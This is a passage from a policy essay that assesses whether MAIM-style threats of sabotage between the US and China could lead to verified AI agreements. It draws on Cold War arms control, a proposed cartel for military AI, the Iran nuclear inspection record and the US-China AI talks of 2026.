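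Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of an assurance depends on power and on a reputation for restraint. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, since a very strong state can break its word with little penalty. Restraint is hard to demonstrate in covert operations, because nobody sees the attacks a government decided against.

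Defenders of MAIM can reasonably answer that Pauly's cases involve strong states pressing weaker ones. Iraq could do little to punish the United States for bad faith, whereas China could sabotage American projects in return, so each side would have some reason to keep its promise. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend formally tying sabotage to concrete national security interests, which would give a rival some idea of the work it could safely pursue. But mutual vulnerability protects both sides only while each can still hurt the other, and MAIM exists because one side may be about to escape that vulnerability.

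### What the inspectors would be checking

Inspection could check two different things, whether a rival's AI projects are still vulnerable to sabotage and whether the rival is obeying agreed limits. To check vulnerability, a state needs to know where the data centers are, whether anyone is burying or armoring them, and whether sabotage would still work. It can learn most of this from outside. To check compliance, it needs some access to the computing itself, to learn what the machines are computing, how large a training run has become, or how much people still direct the research. A rival could pass either check and fail the other, since it could break every treaty limit in vulnerable data centers or obey them all in data centers built deep underground.

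Some of the work done for deterrence would also help verify a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja want to verify the location of advanced chips, and a government could use a register of locations to learn both what it could attack and how many chips its rival owned. Officials who had spent years exchanging such lists would also know one another and have procedures for settling complaints. Hendrycks and Khoja's other main proposal, AI-assisted inspection of data centers, is much closer to checking compliance. A regime that began with locations would therefore have to add new measures before it could enforce a limit on training or recursion.

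Checking that a state obeys agreed limits conflicts with checking that it remains vulnerable to sabotage. A government that had opened its computers to inspectors and stayed within the limits would see no reason to leave them exposed to attack, but checks on vulnerability exist to stop it from protecting them. At some point on the way from threats to a treaty, the parties would have to decide whether a state that complies may protect its computers, and the defenders of MAIM do not say when.

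American and Soviet arms control did move from threats to agreed inspection, but slowly. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses so that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. American and Soviet inspectors began routine visits to each other's missile sites only after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987.

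That second treaty gives the defenders some support. In 1979 NATO said it would station new American missiles in Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in November 1983, but they returned to talks in 1985, and the treaty that followed eliminated the whole class of weapon and allowed on-site inspections. Historians disagree about how much the deployment mattered compared with Mikhail Gorbachev's own wish to end the arms race. But NATO had threatened to deploy its own weapons, not to attack Soviet ones, so Moscow could accept inspectors without worrying that they were scouting targets for a threatened attack.

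### The dead zone and the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think compliance checks will fail for AI however the parties arrive at them. In the Perry World House volume, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They define this zone by whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

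Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn very little about a country's army, so governments could let them in. Warships are manageable because a battleship does not look like a freighter. AI has neither advantage. Software that optimizes a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones, and the same kind of system is used in banks, factories and military headquarters. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI inspections would always expose more than the resulting restraint was worth, and they reject the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

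The argument is strongest against agreements that ban military AI but permit civilian AI. A ceiling on the size of training runs applies to both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Foreign inspectors would still enter buildings full of secrets, so it matters how much their methods reveal. "Dead zone" may therefore be too strong a term for limits on computing power, but it fits a limit on recursion, where inspectors would have to look closely at how a company does its research.

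Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognize. They note that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These differences let outsiders tell them apart, though neither government had made the change for that reason. Hardening made weapons easier to identify here, whereas MAIM's defenders treat it mainly as a provocation.

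Their proposed cartel would create such differences deliberately. Its members would use watermarks and separate hardware and require that people be able to follow a military system's reasoning, and auditors would check compliance. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules to buy advanced military AI or receive security guarantees from members. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products, those that stayed out could lose large markets, and states might help with the expense. Vaynman and Volpe point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began partly as a way to keep competition fair among exporters of civilian nuclear technology and later worked to limit the spread of weapons.

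They doubt that the United States and China could do this as a pair, since other countries and private companies also shape how people use AI. The cartel relies on access to markets and technology. Excluding a country from them is a kind of threat, but it doesn't require anyone to attack a data center.

Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel can work only if reaching AGI first does not give any state a massive chance to eliminate its adversaries, blurring military and civilian technology does not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules do not expose company secrets whose loss would weaken a member elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the first condition, because the case for MAIM rests on one state gaining overwhelming power. If they are right, the cartel would break down when it was needed. If Vaynman and Volpe are right that rivals will reach the important milestones at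 nearly the same time, the cartel is more feasible, but states also have much less reason to sabotage each other.

### Iran

Defenders of MAIM compare it to the standoff over Iran's nuclear program. Iran is a good test of whether threats can lead to inspection, because it has experienced sabotage, a detailed agreement, the collapse of that agreement and open bombing.

| Date | Event | Inspectors' access |
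|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | The Stuxnet worm damages centrifuges, and assassins kill four nuclear scientists | Ordinary visits to declared sites |
| July 2015 | Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, sign a nuclear agreement | From January 2016, much wider access, including centrifuge workshops and uranium mines |
| May 2018 | The United States withdraws and restores sanctions | Wider access continues |
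| November 2020–June 2021 | Assassins kill the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and saboteurs hit the Natanz and Karaj sites | Iran ends the extra inspections in February 2021 |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites | Access to the bombed sites ends |
| November 2026 | The IAEA is still asking to return | Only the undamaged Bushehr power plant |

The defenders can point out that, in Iran's case, a strong agreement followed sabotage. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. Iran also accepted a procedure that could settle disputes over access to a suspicious site within 24 days.

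Sabotage probably did not persuade Iran, however. Iran had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed when Stuxnet struck, and that number more than doubled before the agreement. The 2012 sanctions on Iranian oil and banks did far more damage to the government, and serious bargaining began once the United States was willing to let Iran keep some enrichment. The known killings of scientists stopped in January 2012 and resumed only after the American withdrawal.

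Pauly uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear program to show how assurance can work. The six powers offered relief from sanctions, and the Security Council endorsed the deal. One annex promised training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites against sabotage, which is close to the opposite of MAIM's advice. The parties could offer this protection because Iran had opened the facilities to inspectors, who would notice if it broke the limits.

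The American withdrawal ended the assurance. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left because it thought the terms were too weak and expired too soon. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. After Fakhrizadeh's killing in November 2020, its parliament passed a law requiring higher enrichment and an end to the extra inspections. In April 2021, days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, far closer to the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb.

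An attack that June on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj is even more relevant to MAIM. It wrecked some of the IAEA's surveillance cameras, and Iran kept inspectors from replacing them until December. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras, which the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, called absurd. The claim was convenient for Iran, but any government would have the same sort of suspicion if a foreign intelligence service were sabotaging a site while an outside agency filmed it.

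The June 2025 bombing of Iran came at a worse time. Iran told the IAEA on June 12 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the bombing began that day and the visit never took place. Nobody at the agency knows exactly where the plant is or what is in it. American and Iranian negotiators were also due to meet on June 15.

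*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair its damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). These reports are real evidence that force can set back a nuclear program.

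The damage to verification has lasted just as long. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as of June 13, 2025, and has been unable to check since. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board in November 2026 that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half.

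Pressure has not restored access. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), and Grossi told the Council the following month that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By then, American and Israeli forces had bombed nuclear sites again, in the war that began in February. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refuses to admit inspectors to damaged sites until the war has ended for good and the United States has met Iran's demands. He may be using the war as an excuse, but he is still asking for what Pauly says a coerced state needs, some confidence that cooperation will stop the attacks.

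Iran is an imperfect comparison for China. It could not sabotage American nuclear sites in return, so its case resembles one-sided coercion more than a mutual stand-off. Uranium is also far easier to measure than AI research. Mutual vulnerability might make the United States more careful about keeping its word to China. But the difference in measurement weakens the case for MAIM, since sabotage ruined verification even in a field where inspectors knew what to count and had decades of practice.

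### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that states would not rush to adopt verification "without a strong cause". A year later the United States and China took some first steps together, so we can ask why.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On September 25, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.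 Their statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that Beijing's uses the term "AI."

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on November 10 that it was meant to prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

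These results are modest, and neither country has agreed to inspections or to any limit on its AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. It also extends an old idea, since Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Romanian site Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards on AI but had not defined them. He also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

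No public account of these talks mentions a threat to sabotage AI projects. Governments rarely publicize covert threats, so one may have been made in private. A defender of the theory could add that both sides already know how exposed their data centers are. But if unspoken vulnerability counts as a threat, any agreement would confirm the theory.

The United States did put another kind of pressure on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the chip dispute as fresh friction, but the meeting went ahead. Nothing suggests that the restrictions led China to make concessions on AI safety. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American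 chips it could still buy because it was building its own. If that continues, the United States will have less leverage over China's chip supply and a harder time counting China's chips.

Alarm about the technology itself is a more likely cause. ChinaTechNews reported that the September announcement followed weeks of calls for tighter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, including AI executives. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and then cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first proposal and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. However, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

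The alarm came before the agreement but may not have caused it, since the trade talks also gave both governments reasons to seem cooperative. Still, the agreement weakens the claim that threats are the only realistic first step, because two hostile powers set up a dialogue and an incident channel with no known threat to anyone's data centers. MIRI's staged path and Mazarr's plan propose similar steps. The defenders also make a narrower claim, that governments will not accept inspection or enforceable limits without fear of sabotage. Nothing in 2026 disproved it, because no government accepted either.

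The companies' pledges are the more interesting evidence on that narrower claim. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see how it trains its models and how much of the research AI does. Inspectors need this information to check compliance, and satellites cannot provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI offered this access although no foreign government had threatened them. Both can withdraw the offer, and Beijing has no reason to trust evaluators whom American companies invited in. But if those evaluators learn to detect a recursion without exposing trade secrets, negotiators could use their methods in a treaty, and the methods would not have come from sabotage.

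By then Alexandr Wang, a MAIM co-author and now Meta's chief AI officer, was stressing a different remedy. In an essay published on November 22, he warned that people might lose control of superintelligence and, according to VOA, urged AI researchers to leave the "default path" they were on.
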